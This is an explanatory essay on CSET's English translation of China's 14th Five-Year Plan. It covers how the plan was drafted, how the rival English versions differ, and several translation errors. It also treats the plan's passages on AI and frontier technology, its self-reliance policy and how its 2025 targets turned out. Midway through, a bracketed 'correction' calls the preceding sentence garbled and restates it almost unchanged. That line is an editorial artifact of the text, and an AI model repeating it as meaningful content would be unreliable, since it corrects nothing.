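# CSET's English translation of China's 14th Five-Year Plan and 2035 objectives

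## How the plan was written and how it came into English

The 14th Five-Year Plan is China's national programme for economic and social development for 2021 to 2025, with a short set of goals for 2035. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, approved it in March 2021. Two months later the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, published a complete English translation. The plan covers nearly everything a government does, from computer chips and basic research to pensions, grain and Taiwan. The Chinese text contains many Party slogans that have no settled English equivalents, so readers who don't know Chinese depend heavily on the translators.

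China launched its first five-year plan in 1953 and had completed thirteen by 2020, with a pause for economic adjustment from 1963 to 1965, according to state broadcaster CGTN's *China unveils final version of 14th Five-Year Plan, long-range goals* (2021). CSET's *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan* (2021) opens with the plan's purpose, which is to make the state's strategic intentions clear, set the focus of government work, and guide the behaviour of companies and other market players. In practice, the plan is a very long statement of priorities with relatively few numbers.

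### From the Proposal to the Outline

The plan began with the Communist Party, where a drafting group under Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, started work in the spring of 2020, with Premier Li Keqiang as one of his deputies. In late October the Central Committee approved the group's text, the Proposal, at its fifth plenum (a full meeting). *China's 14th Five-Year Plan* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) describes the committee as a body of 376 top Party officials. Xinhua, the state news agency, published the Proposal on 3 November. The State Council, China's cabinet, then expanded the Proposal into a draft of the full plan, the Outline, and submitted the draft to the legislature at its annual session the following March.

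CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2020) notes in its introduction that the Proposal gives the plan's directions but not its targets, and a comparison with the Outline confirms this. The Proposal's passage on the environment promises more efficient use of resources and a continued fall in pollution. The Outline repeats the passage almost word for word but adds figures: energy use per unit of GDP down by 13.5%, carbon dioxide per unit of GDP down by 18%, and forest cover up to 24.1%. The passage on the economy likewise gains targets for research spending (growth of more than 7% a year) and the share of people living in towns (65%). Anyone who had read the Proposal in November 2020 therefore already knew the Outline's direction and much of its phrasing, but not the size of its targets.

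Sources give different dates for the Outline because they confuse the vote with the publication. The legislature passed it on Thursday 11 March 2021, at the closing meeting of the session. CGTN reports that the full text was published on Saturday 13 March, and one of the state's English versions has that date at the top. CSET dates the Chinese text to 12 March, although the government web page it links to has 13 March in its address.

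This document is the longest public version of the plan, although the word "outline" (纲要) suggests in English a summary of something longer. CSET points out that the Chinese government gave the same label to the longest and most authoritative versions of earlier plans. The document runs to more than 70,000 Chinese characters, or about 140 pages in CSET's English. It has 19 parts, divided into 65 articles, most of which are divided into sections. (CSET translates 章 as "article" and the state's translators use "chapter", so CSET's Article IV is their Chapter 4.) Numbered tables hold much of the concrete detail. The first lists twenty indicators for 2025 and marks each as binding on governments or merely anticipated; others list research fields, scientific facilities and railway lines.

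The plan's broad goals for 2035 take up one long paragraph in Article III. By then, China is to have "basically realized" socialist modernization, made major breakthroughs in the technologies it most wants to master, and raised income per head to that of a mid-level developed country. CSET treats the inclusion of a section on 2035 as what distinguishes this plan from earlier ones.

### The English versions

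CSET studies emerging technology and security and runs a programme that translates Chinese policy documents into English. It has translated documents as varied as a Beijing city policy on bringing AI into local industries, the Commerce Ministry's export restrictions that complicated a sale of TikTok, and the 2019 budget of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Tech-Related Chinese National Strategies* (2022), an overview of the technology strategies it had translated by then, puts the 14th Five-Year Plan first. Each translation opens with a cover sheet that names the translator and editor and links to the Chinese source. Etcetera Language Group, a translation company, translated both the Proposal and the Outline, and Ben Murphy, then CSET's translation lead, edited them.

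CSET's English version of the Proposal came out on 1 December 2020, four weeks after the Chinese version. The next English text came from Zichen Wang, a Xinhua journalist who writes a personal newsletter, Pekingnology. While the legislature was still sitting in March 2021, he posted the 142-page draft of the Outline online and began translating the parts he thought his subscribers would want. In *Select translations of the 14th FYP (2021-2025) and Objectives through 2035*, he wrote that he knew of no full English version, had relied on the translation program DeepL, and had mainly filtered the material himself. He also warned that the draft could still change, though perhaps only slightly, before the vote made it final and binding. The second instalment, *Part II of select translations of 14th FYP (2021-2025)*, reaches page 102 and includes the whole chapter on the Belt and Road, China's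 programme of infrastructure and trade links abroad.

Wang printed the Chinese above his English, which is useful because the machine translation contains mistakes. It has "broadband semiconductors" for wide-bandgap semiconductors (materials such as silicon carbide, which are good for high voltages) and "lumpectomy robots" for robots used in keyhole surgery. CSET translated both terms correctly. Wang's version is better in at least one place, where the draft discusses new varieties of 农业微生物. He correctly has "agricultural microorganisms", while CSET has "agricultural biologic products".

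CSET's full text followed on 12 May 2021. It is the earliest complete English version with a firm date.

The Chinese state produced two English versions of its own, which are easy to confuse. The better known is Central Compilation & Translation Press' *The Outline of the 14th Five-Year Plan for Economic and Social Development* (2021), a 318-page book from September 2021 whose translators work at the Party's Central Academy of Party History and Literature. The other was online by 9 August 2021, when a Fujian provincial government website posted the Chinese government's *Outline of the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021-2025)* (2021) and credited it to a translation portal. Beijing Review's *CIPG launches translation portal* (2020) reported that the portal belongs to China International Publishing Group and two affiliated institutes, and is meant to give translators standard English for official Chinese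 terms. The portal's copy may be older than Fujian's.

The online text is a separate translation from the book. Its title has "Vision 2035" where the book has "Long-Range Objectives through the Year 2035", and its eighth chapter is "Strengthening Manufacturing" where the book has "Implementing the Manufacturing Powerhouse Strategy". The legal database of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has a bilingual copy of the Chinese government's *Outline of the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021-2025)*, with the Chinese before each English paragraph. It is probably the most convenient tool for checking CSET's wording.

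### Brackets, notes and "powerhouse"

CSET's translators stay close to the Chinese, even where this makes the English awkward. They put the Chinese in brackets after slogans and terms with no obvious English equivalent, and they explain some of these terms in notes. One note, for example, explains that the "two centennial objectives" are Party goals for 2021 and for about 2049. The translators put their own additions to the text in square brackets.

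The bracketed Chinese is useful in a passage on how the state should pick the leaders of research projects. CSET's English has "announcing rankings" (揭榜挂帅) and "horse races" (赛马), without a note, and few readers could guess what either involves. The first phrase literally describes someone who takes down a public notice and assumes command. The state posts a problem, and whoever can show the ability to solve it gets to lead the work. The online state version replaces both phrases with a competition for "selecting the best candidates to lead key research projects", which is much clearer but omits the two slogans. Readers of CSET's version can search for the Chinese terms and find other documents that discuss them.

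The hardest single word to translate is 强国 (*qiangguo*), literally "strong nation", which the Outline uses throughout for manufacturing, science, education, talent, transport and sport. CSET's translators chose "powerhouse", and in a note they give "superpower" as an alternative and refer the reader to a longer discussion elsewhere. Five months earlier, in CSET's translation of the Proposal, they had used "superpower", so that China is to become a "cultural superpower", an "educational superpower" and a "sports superpower" by 2035. The Outline translation uses "powerhouse" for all three. A reader comparing the two translations might well conclude, wrongly, that Beijing had toned down its ambitions over the winter, when the Chinese word had not changed.

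"Powerhouse" seems a better choice than "superpower" because a country can be very good at sport or patents without being a superpower in the sense that the United States is one.

[Correction: the sentence above is garbled. It should read: "Powerhouse" is the better choice, for a plain reason: a country can be very good at sport or patents without being a superpower in the sense that the United States is one.]

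China's official translators use "powerhouse" for manufacturing in the September book, so the word does not come from Western translators softening or sharpening the original.

### Slips in CSET's text

Some of the mistakes are harmless once a reader knows about them. The English title of the 2020 Proposal has "Long-Range Objectives for 2030", but the Chinese title beneath it has 2035 (二〇三五). The wrong year is also in the web address and was still in the title on CSET's web page for the document. Three articles have the wrong Roman numerals in the Outline's contents list: XXVI appears as XXIV, XXXVIII as XXVIII, and XLII as LXII. Each wrong number also belongs to another article, so a citation of "Article LXII" could mean the one on global economic governance or the one on Taiwan.

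In the table of indicators, CSET gives the 2025 targets for grain and energy production capacity as "<6.5" and "<46" (in hundreds of millions of tons). Both signs must be the wrong way round. The targets are binding and listed under security, and a government worried about food is unlikely to require farmers to grow less grain than the 650 million tons a year they were already exceeding.

That harvest figure is also wrong. CSET's translators convert 1.3 trillion catties to "about 860 million tons", but a mainland Chinese catty is half a kilogram, which makes 650 million metric tons, the figure the Chinese government gives in English. The translators may have used Taiwan's 600-gram catty and converted to American short tons, which gives 860 million.

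The most misleading slip is in a passage on stock market listings, where the drafters call for a bigger role for the 创业板. A translator's note identifies this as the Growth Enterprise Market of the Hong Kong Stock Exchange. Hong Kong and Shenzhen both have boards with that Chinese name, but the passage is about Shenzhen's, which is known in English as ChiNext. The sentence deals with domestic listings and pairs the board with Shanghai's STAR Market, and the online state translation uses "ChiNext". The note would lead a reader to think that Beijing meant to send its technology start-ups to Hong Kong for capital.

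The same sentence also has a less obvious problem. CSET translates 硬科技 ("hard technology") as "key and core technology", almost the same phrase it uses for 关键核心技术, an important term for the technologies that China wants to master itself. Searching the English for that term will therefore also return this passage, where the Chinese uses a different term.

### The Proposal for the next plan

In October 2025 the Central Committee adopted its Proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan, and this time Xinhua released an English version within days, on 28 October. CSET still published its own translation on 13 February 2026, again with Etcetera as translator and Murphy as editor. Murphy's reason, given in the first note in CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), was that in his opinion Xinhua's English "glosses over much of the nuance" of the Chinese. CSET did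 not need to justify its May 2021 translation of the 14th plan this way, because there was no dated official English version at the time.

The new translation has far more notes than the Outline, with fourteen in the first eight pages compared with five. The translators have again changed how they translate *qiangguo*, as one note explains. They now write "world power" where they judge the sense to be geopolitical and keep "powerhouse" for particular fields, such as manufacturing. Despite the careful annotation, the cover sheet wrongly credits the document to the Fifth Plenum, though the text beneath it correctly names the Fourth.

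Murphy's complaint is about Xinhua's 2025 text, but the 2021 versions give some idea of how far it applies more generally. The online state translation does smooth away slogans, as with the horse races, which makes it harder to track Party language from one document to the next. But literal English can obscure the meaning. CSET's Outline tells officials to adopt a "bottom-line mindset" (底线思维), while the state's translators have them "evaluate worst-case scenarios", which is what the phrase means.

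## What the plan says about artificial intelligence and frontier technology

The Outline has no chapter on artificial intelligence. CSET's translation mentions AI by name in nine places, across five of the 65 articles, usually as one item in a list. The two fullest passages are table entries totaling three sentences. With so little text, readers have to infer a good deal from where the term appears and what appears beside it.

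### AI among the frontier sciences

The first section of Article IV, which deals with national science, covers laboratories. The state will set up national laboratories in quantum information, photonics and microelectronics, network communications, AI, biotechnology and drugs, and modern energy. These laboratories are to lead the research system. The plan does not specify their number or budget.

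The next section of Article IV covers projects. AI heads a list of frontier fields in which the state will run large "forward-looking and strategic" programmes. A separate list covers fields tied to the country's "pressing and long-term needs": infectious disease, medical equipment, key components and materials, and oil and gas.

Table 2 gives details of the frontier list. Its entry on "new generation AI", a term also used in the State Council's 2017 national AI plan, calls for breakthroughs in basic theory and for the development of dedicated chips and "open-source algorithm platforms" such as deep learning frameworks. Dedicated chips are processors designed for the arithmetic of neural networks (mostly multiplying large grids of numbers), which they do much faster than general-purpose processors. Deep learning frameworks are software libraries for defining and training neural networks.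 A framework works out how to adjust the network's internal numbers after each error, so programmers don't have to write that code afresh. In 2021 the two leading frameworks, Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, were both American. The plan is very concerned with dependence on foreign technology, which is probably why it includes frameworks.

The entry ends by listing "learning inference and decision-making", images and graphics, voice and video, and natural language as areas for innovation. "Learning, reasoning and decision-making" would be a more natural translation of the first item (学习推理与决策). 推理 can mean either reasoning or inference, but AI engineers use "inference" in the much narrower sense of running a trained model.

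AI is one of seven fields in the table. Each entry has several aims, of which these are examples:

| Field | One aim | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| New generation AI | Dedicated chips | Processors built for neural networks |
| Quantum information | A prototype general quantum computer | A machine that calculates with quantum states and can run different programs |
| Integrated circuits | Chip design tools | Software for laying out and checking circuits |
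| Brain science and brain-inspired research | A "mesoscopic" map of the brain's connections | Wiring between groups of neurons, coarser than single cells and finer than whole regions |
| Genetics and biotechnology | Major new varieties of crops, livestock and fish | Breeding that draws on genome research |
| Clinical medicine and health | Regenerative medicine | Repairing or regrowing damaged tissue |
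| Deep space, deep earth, deep sea and polar exploration | Reusable space transport | Launch vehicles that fly more than once |

Some of these aims are much easier to check than others. The exploration entry also includes heavy icebreakers and the fourth phase of the lunar programme. It is easy to find out whether China has built the ships, but nobody can say with confidence whether a country has made "breakthroughs in cutting-edge basic theories" of AI. Even the aim for AI chips is imprecise, since Huawei and other Chinese companies were already making some in 2021.

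Article IX also covers future industries. CSET's heading translates the Chinese term (未来产业) as "the future of industry", but it means industries that are still to come. The plan names hydrogen and energy storage, deep-sea and aerospace development, genetic and quantum technology, next-generation networks, and brain-inspired intelligence. The state will set up research institutes for these industries in places that already have strong universities and factories, back several technical routes at once, and create "application scenarios", real settings where companies can try out a technology.

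AI is missing from this list, except for brain-inspired intelligence, which is computing modelled on how neurons work. The most likely reason is that the drafters saw AI as an industry China already had. The article's only overall figure is for a different group, the "strategic emerging industries" such as information technology, biotechnology and electric vehicles, which are to exceed 17% of GDP.

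### AI as an industry

Article XV, on the digital economy, treats AI as a product. The Chinese government's online English version titles the article "Pole Position in the Digital Economy", which sounds more competitive than CSET's more literal "Build new advantages in the digital economy".

The article's first section lists "key AI algorithms" alongside high-end chips, operating systems and sensors. The plan calls for research breakthroughs and "iterative applications" in all of these areas, which means putting a product to use early and improving it through successive versions. It also calls for faster work on neural chips (hardware that imitates neurons) and DNA data storage. The same section supports open-source communities and encourages companies to publish source code and hardware designs, so the open-source frameworks in Table 2 are part of a wider policy. The next section lists AI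 as one of five digital industries for the state to "cultivate and expand", along with big data, blockchain, cloud computing and cybersecurity.

Table 8 sets out seven key industries of the digital economy. AI comes sixth, between blockchain and virtual reality, a placing that looks odd now, though the order may mean nothing. The entry has four aims:

- AI datasets for key industries. These are collections of examples, such as labelled hospital scans, from which a model learns.
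- "Algorithmic reasoning training scenarios". The phrase is nearly as obscure in Chinese (算法推理训练场景). It probably means settings, real or simulated, in which developers can train algorithms and run them.
- Smart products, with medical equipment, "delivery vehicles" and identification systems as examples. The Chinese for the vehicles (智能运载工具) covers any craft that carries people or goods, so it is much broader than delivery vans.
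- An open platform "for the generalization and industrialization of AI".

CSET mistranslates the last item. The Chinese (通用化和行业性人工智能开放平台) refers to open AI platforms, some for general use and some for particular industries. Such platforms let other companies build a large firm's tools, such as speech recognition, into their own products. CSET's translation uses the word "generalization", which a machine learning specialist could take to mean a model's ability to handle cases it was not trained on. Other readers might take it as a hint of human-level general AI. CSET uses "generalization" for the same Chinese word in Article LVII, on the defence industry, where it almost certainly refers to common parts and designs.

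AI also appears in Table 16, in the article on education. The table lists AI, integrated circuits, the industrial internet and energy storage as fields for joint training bases where graduate students will learn alongside industry.

Beyond the nine places, the Outline often uses the words "smart" and "intelligentized" (智能化), applying them to tractors, elderly care, coal mines, parking lots and courts. Some of these uses plainly involve AI, such as autonomous driving and the software for reading medical images in Table 9, which lists ten settings for digital technology. Many of the others could be ordinary automation with sensors and a database. CSET's translation also uses "intelligentization" for a different word, 智慧化, in the article on cities, which makes the usage slightly less clear. Counting everything "intelligentized" as AI policy would greatly overstate how much AI policy the Outline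 contains.

### Computing infrastructure

Article XI is mainly about roads, railways and power stations, but it opens with "new infrastructure". The plan proposes a national system of big data centres, organised around several hub nodes, with "smart scheduling" of computing power. Scheduling means sending each job to a centre with spare capacity, so data centres can be far from the cities that use them.

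The plan also calls for supercomputing centres at exascale and at ten times exascale. An exascale machine does a billion billion calculations a second, a speed that no computer in the public rankings had reached by March 2021. Such machines are mostly used for scientific simulation, for example of weather or nuclear physics, so they matter less to AI than the data centres do. The plan sets no figure for data centre capacity, though it does set one for mobile networks, with 56% of users to be on 5G. Article XXXIX also calls for data centres to be more energy efficient.

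### Weapons and policing

Part Sixteen, on the armed forces, opens with a call to combine mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. These terms refer roughly to engines and armour, networks and sensors, and AI, respectively. Article LVI then calls for faster development of "intelligentized weapons and equipment". The plan does not define this phrase, name any weapon, or address how much a machine may decide without a person.

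Article LVII lists AI among the fields in which the state is to plan military and civilian development together, along with maritime affairs, aerospace, cyberspace, biotechnology, new energy and quantum technology. Military and civilian laboratories are to share resources, and research results are to pass in both directions. The policy is close in substance to "military-civil fusion", although that better-known slogan does not appear. An AI company or university department would therefore have reason to expect some interest from the armed forces.

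Article LV applies the same vocabulary to the police. It includes a big data platform for public order and what CSET translates as an "intelligentized social safety net". The article is about crime, terrorism, petitions and local disputes, and "safety net" here refers to prevention and surveillance, though the phrase suggests unemployment benefit to an English reader.

### What the 2021 text leaves out

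The Outline doesn't mention large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The nearest phrase is "natural language recognition and processing" in Table 2, which was the ordinary name for the whole field of getting computers to handle text and speech. OpenAI had published GPT-3 in May 2020, so the technology existed during the drafting, but ChatGPT came out more than a year and a half after the legislature voted. The Outline also doesn't mention general-purpose AI, meaning a system that can do most of what people can. It describes AI that recognises images, drives vehicles and helps doctors.

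The plan also sets no numerical target for AI. The closest indicator, in Table 1, is for the core industries of the digital economy to grow from 7.8% of GDP in 2020 to 10% in 2025. That category includes far more than AI, so China could reach 10% with hardly any growth in AI. The 2017 AI plan had already set a target for 2025 of a core AI industry worth more than 400 billion yuan.

### Rules, ethics and data

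The plan proposes rules for particular uses of technology, but no general law on AI. Under Article XVIII, the state is to "explore" a regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles, online medical care, financial technology (fintech) and smart delivery. In Chinese official prose, "explore" usually means that officials will try something out, often in a few places, before anyone commits to a permanent system. The state is also to improve the laws in these areas and the rules on ethical review, in which a committee examines a project before it goes ahead, as hospitals do with drug trials.

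The Outline goes a little further on fintech. Article XXI calls for risk assessment of financial innovations and for exploring ways to correct or suspend new products. This is about the closest the Outline comes to a power to withdraw software already in use. Its general approach is more relaxed. Article XXII calls for "inclusive and prudent regulation" of new industries, which in practice gives companies room to experiment first.

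The plan devotes only half a sentence to science ethics. In Article VI, it promises to improve "the S&T [science and technology] ethics system," next to a clause on honesty in research. The section is mainly about encouraging entrepreneurs, and it doesn't mention AI or explain what the ethics system should forbid.

The plan is much more specific about data, which affects AI directly because models learn from it. It treats data as a factor of production, like land or labour, that people should be able to own, value and trade. Article XVIII therefore calls for property rights in data, trading platforms, and rules for settling disputes. Under Article XVII, the state is to open up valuable public datasets on company registration, health, transport and weather, and run a pilot in which authorised operators handle government data.

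The same passage in Article XVIII calls for restrictions, including security assessments, stronger protection for data that touch on national interests, trade secrets or personal privacy, and different levels of protection for different kinds of data. Data may cross the border in a "secure and orderly" way. The plan also calls for faster work on basic laws on data security and personal information, and the legislature's standing committee passed both laws within six months. This passage probably had the most immediate effect of all the governance passages that bear on AI.

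Article XVIII ends by discussing international rules for cyberspace, which China wants to negotiate mainly through the United Nations. Its examples cover data security, digital currency and digital taxes, but not AI.

### "AI security technology"

One line connects AI with 安全 (*anquan*), which can mean "safety" or "security". In CSET's translation, the cybersecurity section of Article XVIII calls on the state to "accelerate the innovation of AI security technology". The Chinese term, 人工智能安全技术, could grammatically also be translated as "AI safety technology". It could refer to software that uses AI to catch intruders on a network, or to ways of protecting AI systems from attack, for example from someone who slips false examples into the training data. It could also refer to what English-speaking researchers call AI safety, the effort to make AI systems reliable and keep them from doing harm.

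Judging by the surrounding text, CSET's choice of "security" is right. The clause just before the word is about key cybersecurity technologies, and the clause after it is about making the cybersecurity industry more competitive. The rest of the section is about networks, infrastructure and tracing attacks.

But the choice of English word alone is weak evidence, because translators of the Outline use "safety" and "security" loosely. CSET describes development as "safer" where the Chinese government's version has "secured". CSET calls Article LIV "public safety", while the official title is "Public Security", even though the article covers factory accidents, food, medicines and disasters. CSET isn't consistent either. In the article on manufacturing, it writes of the "safety" of supply chains, although the worry there is plainly that foreigners might cut them off.

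The line shows that in 2021 the drafters thought AI and 安全 were linked closely enough to deserve public support for research. It doesn't show whether they worried about AI systems escaping human control. Nothing near the line points to that worry, but the phrase is broad enough to include it. Article LII makes an equally broad promise to maintain security in "new fields" (新兴领域), without giving examples. The 2017 AI plan is better evidence on this point, because it had already called for the ability to assess and control AI's 安全 risks by 2025.

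The plan's treatment of biotechnology gives some idea of how it handles a technology whose dangers were a pressing concern. It has one clause on the dangers of AI but a whole section of Article LIV on 生物安全 (biosafety, or biosecurity), written in 2021 while the pandemic was still going on. That section covers monitoring and early warning, supervision of high-level laboratories, a mechanism for assessing the risks of biotechnology research, the implementation of a dedicated law, and a promise to help write international rules.

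## What the plan says about self-reliance, and what became of its targets

The lists of chips, frameworks and quantum computers serve the broader aim of self-reliance in science and technology. Part Two of the Outline, on innovation, opens by presenting "S&T self-reliance and self-improvement" (科技自立自强) as the "strategic support" for the country's development, in CSET's translation. This means China should be able to invent and make the technologies its economy and armed forces depend on, so that no foreign government can do much harm by cutting off the supply.

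"Self-improvement" is a poor translation of 自强, which means making oneself strong, because in English it suggests personal development. Chinese readers know the term from the Self-Strengthening Movement of the late nineteenth century, when Qing officials bought and copied Western guns and ships after losing wars to Western powers. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English version of the next plan from a technical assistance project on Chinese legal reform, uses the better "self-strengthening". The state's online translation of the 2021 Outline omits the idea from this sentence and says only that science and technology are growing in "strategic importance". CSET's habit of translating literally helps here, because a reader of the state's smoother English would miss the main point of Part Two.

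The technology objectives for 2035 are short and have no numbers. China is to have made "major breakthroughs" in key and core technologies (关键核心技术) and to have entered "the first rank of innovation-oriented countries". The state's online version translates the second objective as being "a global leader in innovation", but the Chinese word, 前列, means the front rows, so China could meet the objective with several countries still ahead of it. The wording is so loose that Beijing is unlikely to announce in 2035 that it failed.

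### How the state means to get there

Article IV begins with 新型举国体制, which CSET translates as "the new structure for leveraging national capabilities". "New whole-nation system" would be more literal. Under the old whole-nation system, the state chose a goal and moved people and money towards it from every institution it controlled. China used this system to build its atomic bomb and later to win Olympic medals. The new one has to work in a market economy, where many of the best engineers work for companies that the state doesn't own.

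For public research, this means reorganising the state key laboratories, an older network of several hundred labs, alongside the new national ones. The state will also build large shared facilities, such as a hard X-ray laser and a station for observing cosmic rays, and write a ten-year plan for basic research. Article IV calls for China to develop and make its own high-end scientific instruments, which would reduce its laboratories' reliance on imports.

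The measures in Article V to increase companies' R&D spending rely mainly on tax. The Chinese text, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年规划和 2035 年远景目标纲要*, refers to an *extra* deduction (加计扣除) for R&D expenses. CSET translates this as "the deduction of R&D expenses", which makes it sound like ordinary accounting. With the extra deduction, a company that spends 100 yuan on research might subtract 200 from its taxable profit. At a tax rate of 25%, the extra 100 saves it 25 yuan, in effect a state subsidy for a quarter of its research spending.

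Buying the first unit of a new Chinese machine tool is riskier than buying a proven German one, but if every factory waits for another to go first, the Chinese maker never gets the orders it needs to improve. The plan therefore expands insurance compensation for "first units", and Article VIII extends this support to first batches of materials and first versions of software. The plan also calls for government purchasing to favour innovative products.

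Overseers of state-owned companies judge managers partly on whether the company's assets keep their value, which gives managers a good reason to avoid research that may fail. Article V proposes research reserves that are held in separate accounts and exempt from that test. It also calls for research spending at the central government's industrial companies to grow significantly faster than the national average.

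Article VII changes how the state hands out research money. Officials are to do less "dividing money and assets and designating projects", and chief engineers are to be responsible for whole projects. The article also includes 揭榜挂帅, an open call that CSET mistranslates as "announcing rankings", probably because 榜 can mean a ranked list as well as a posted notice, the meaning intended here. In a "horse race", by contrast, several teams work on the same problem at once and the state backs whichever gets ahead. The state accepts some wasted money to reduce the risk of picking the wrong team.

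The plan's language is most defensive on manufacturing. Article VIII calls for "independent controllability" (自主可控), meaning that China should own or control a technology well enough that outsiders can't cut it off. The state will "guide the key links of production chains to remain in the country" and find more than one source for what China still buys abroad. It will also "make up for shortcomings and forge advantages". The Chinese phrase refers to short and long planks, after the barrel that holds water only up to its shortest plank. The short planks include basic components, basic software and materials, and the long ones include high-speed rail, power equipment and shipbuilding.

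Article LIII, on economic security, applies the phrase 卡脖子 to seeds. Literally "seizing by the neck", it is a common Chinese expression for a foreign hold over a vital technology, and CSET's "stranglehold" is a good translation. The phrase does not appear in the articles on science or manufacturing, where a foreign reader would expect to find it next to chips.

### Self-reliance with the door open

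Alongside self-reliance, the plan seeks more foreign involvement in China's research and economy. Article VII calls for China to "more actively plug into the global innovation network", open its national research programmes further to foreigners, look into a global research fund and let foreign scientists hold posts in Chinese academic bodies. Article VI adds better terms for permanent residence and a possible skills-based immigration system. Article XIII calls for more imports of advanced technology and important equipment, and lets foreign-owned companies take part in national research projects.

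Under the plan's slogan of "dual circulation" (双循环), domestic production and demand are to be the mainstay of China's economy, while trade and foreign investment continue and strengthen it.

Countries usually catch up by importing equipment, and the drafters don't seem troubled by the obvious tension between doing so and wanting to stop needing imports. But the plan also depends on the consent of other governments, which the drafters could not control. The US government, for example, can stop Americans from joining a research programme that a Chinese ministry has opened to them.

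### Which targets bind anyone

Table 1 marks eight of its twenty indicators as binding: years of schooling, five environmental measures, grain production capacity, and energy production capacity. The other twelve are anticipated, including all three under "innovation drivers," which are growth in research and development (R&D) spending, the number of high-value invention patents, and the digital economy's share of GDP.

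Two more targets appear outside the table and have neither label. Article IV sets a target for basic research to exceed 8% of all R&D spending, and Article IX contains the 17% target for strategic emerging industries.

Article LXV explains what the labels mean. (CSET writes "expected" there and "anticipated" in the table for the same category.) For binding indicators, the plan assigns responsibility and sets a schedule, and governments are to direct public resources to meet it. For anticipated indicators, the plan relies mainly on companies and other market players, and the government is to create good conditions for them. The patent target was an anticipated indicator, so no ministry would have broken an obligation if China had missed it.

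Officials still have reasons to pursue the anticipated targets. Under the same article, they break the main indicators down into annual goals, and progress on the plan counts in the evaluation of departments, local leaders and individual cadres, so a mayor who wants promotion has a reason to care about patents even though nobody has ordered the city to produce them. Central funds go first to the plan's major tasks and projects. The Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership, reviews progress at the midpoint and the end, and any change to the plan needs a proposal from the State Council and approval from the legislature's standing committee. Article LXIV leaves timetables for the details of science policy and the digital economy to follow-on plans.

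### The results

Most of the results below come from the 2025 column in EUCLERA's version of the 15th plan's table of indicators. The figures for basic research and the 2020 share for emerging industries come from other official statistics.

| Measure | 2020 | Target for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of R&D spending | – | over 7% a year | 9.1% in the 2025 column |
| High-value patents per 10,000 people | 6.3 | 12 | 16 |
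| Core digital industries, share of GDP | 7.8% | 10% | 10.5% (2024) |
| Basic research, share of R&D spending | about 6% | over 8% | about 6.9% (2024) |
| Strategic emerging industries, share of GDP | under 12% | over 17% | not in the 15th plan's table |

The 9.1% figure is probably growth in 2025 alone, because the same column lists GDP growth of 5%, also a one-year number. The target was for average growth over five years, which can be roughly estimated from total spending. The 15th plan puts R&D spending at 2.8% of a GDP of just over 140 trillion yuan, or about 3.9 trillion, up from about 2.4 trillion in 2020. That is growth of about 10% a year before adjusting for inflation, and Chinese prices rose little over the period, so China comfortably beat the 7% target.

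The patent result looks the most impressive but is the least trustworthy. China's patent office counts an invention patent as high-value if it passes any one of five tests, such as staying in force for more than ten years or having an equivalent abroad. Another test is belonging to a strategic emerging industry, so a mediocre battery patent can qualify. Officials whose evaluations depend on the count will also find ways to raise it.

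Basic research very probably missed its target share of R&D spending. That share would have had to rise by more than a full percentage point in 2025, after rising by less than one in the previous four years. The target was hard to reach because total spending was growing so fast. To gain share, basic research had to grow faster than company spending on product development, which the plan was also subsidising. The 15th plan's silence on emerging industries is only weak evidence that their 17% target was missed, since that target was not in the earlier table either.

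The binding label was a poor guide to what China achieved. Governments had to meet the binding target of cutting carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 18%, but the new table shows that China narrowly missed it, with a cut of 17.7%. China beat all three innovation targets, which were not binding.

The new plan nevertheless declares that "the principal objectives and tasks" of the old one "have been accomplished with success". The 2021 Outline has almost the same sentence about the plan before it, but without the word "principal". The addition may mean nothing, but it allows for a few missed targets.

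The new table also confirms that the grain and energy targets, which CSET printed with "less than" signs, were minimums. Grain capacity in 2025 was 1.39 trillion catties, or 695 million tons, and energy capacity was equivalent to 5.13 billion tons of coal. If CSET's signs were right, China broke two binding limits and then set itself higher numbers for 2030. (EUCLERA's table has a slip of its own here, giving energy capacity as 51.3 *billion* tons, ten times too much. The unit should be hundreds of millions.)

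### Where the science in Chinese patents comes from

All five technology targets measure effort or size, not how much China still depends on other countries. For example, a phone maker adds to the digital economy's share of GDP whether its processors come from Shanghai or Taiwan, and a laboratory adds to R&D spending when it buys an American microscope.

For seeds, officials did report on dependence itself. A review of the plan period on the National Bureau of Statistics of China's website (2025) describes the seed "stranglehold" as eased (缓解), with domestically bred varieties on more than 95% of crop land. "Eased" is a modest claim, and agriculture officials were already citing the same 95% when the Outline was being drafted. The figure also does not measure seed quality.

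Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, tried to measure dependence on foreign science across the whole economy. The natural method would be to see which papers Chinese patents cite, but citations at China's patent office favour papers in Chinese and are patchy before 2010. So they compared wording instead:

1. They took 6.7 million invention patents produced in China and used machine translations of the titles and abstracts.
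2. They searched these for scientific phrases, using a dictionary of 27 million phrases from papers published since 1900.
3. For each phrase, they found the earlier papers that contained it and divided the credit equally among them.
4. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author and added up the shares by year.

Chinese papers supplied 1% of the science that these patents drew on in 2000 and 26% in 2025. The American share fell from 32% to 17% over the same period, and China overtook the United States in 2021. The gap is wider for specialised knowledge. When a patent and a paper share a combination of four or more phrases, the paper is Chinese in 41% of cases and American in 12%. In eight of eleven fields that the US government treats as critical, including semiconductors and AI, Chinese patents now draw more on Chinese papers than on American ones. The exceptions are biotechnology,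 quantum technology and high-performance computing, where the American lead is small.

Machine translation could have skewed this, since Chinese and American scientists sometimes use different words for the same thing. To check, Chen and Esposito looked at inventions patented in both countries. The Chinese share was 23% using the translated Chinese text and 21% using the English text filed in the United States, so translation doesn't seem to matter much.

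A more serious problem is that a shared phrase doesn't show where the inventor learned the idea. Suppose American chemists coined a term in 1985 and 10,000 papers have used it since, 4,000 of them Chinese. If a new Chinese patent uses that term, the measure gives Chinese science 40% of the credit, even if the inventor learned the idea from an American textbook. Part of the rise must therefore reflect a real but different achievement, the enormous growth in Chinese publishing.

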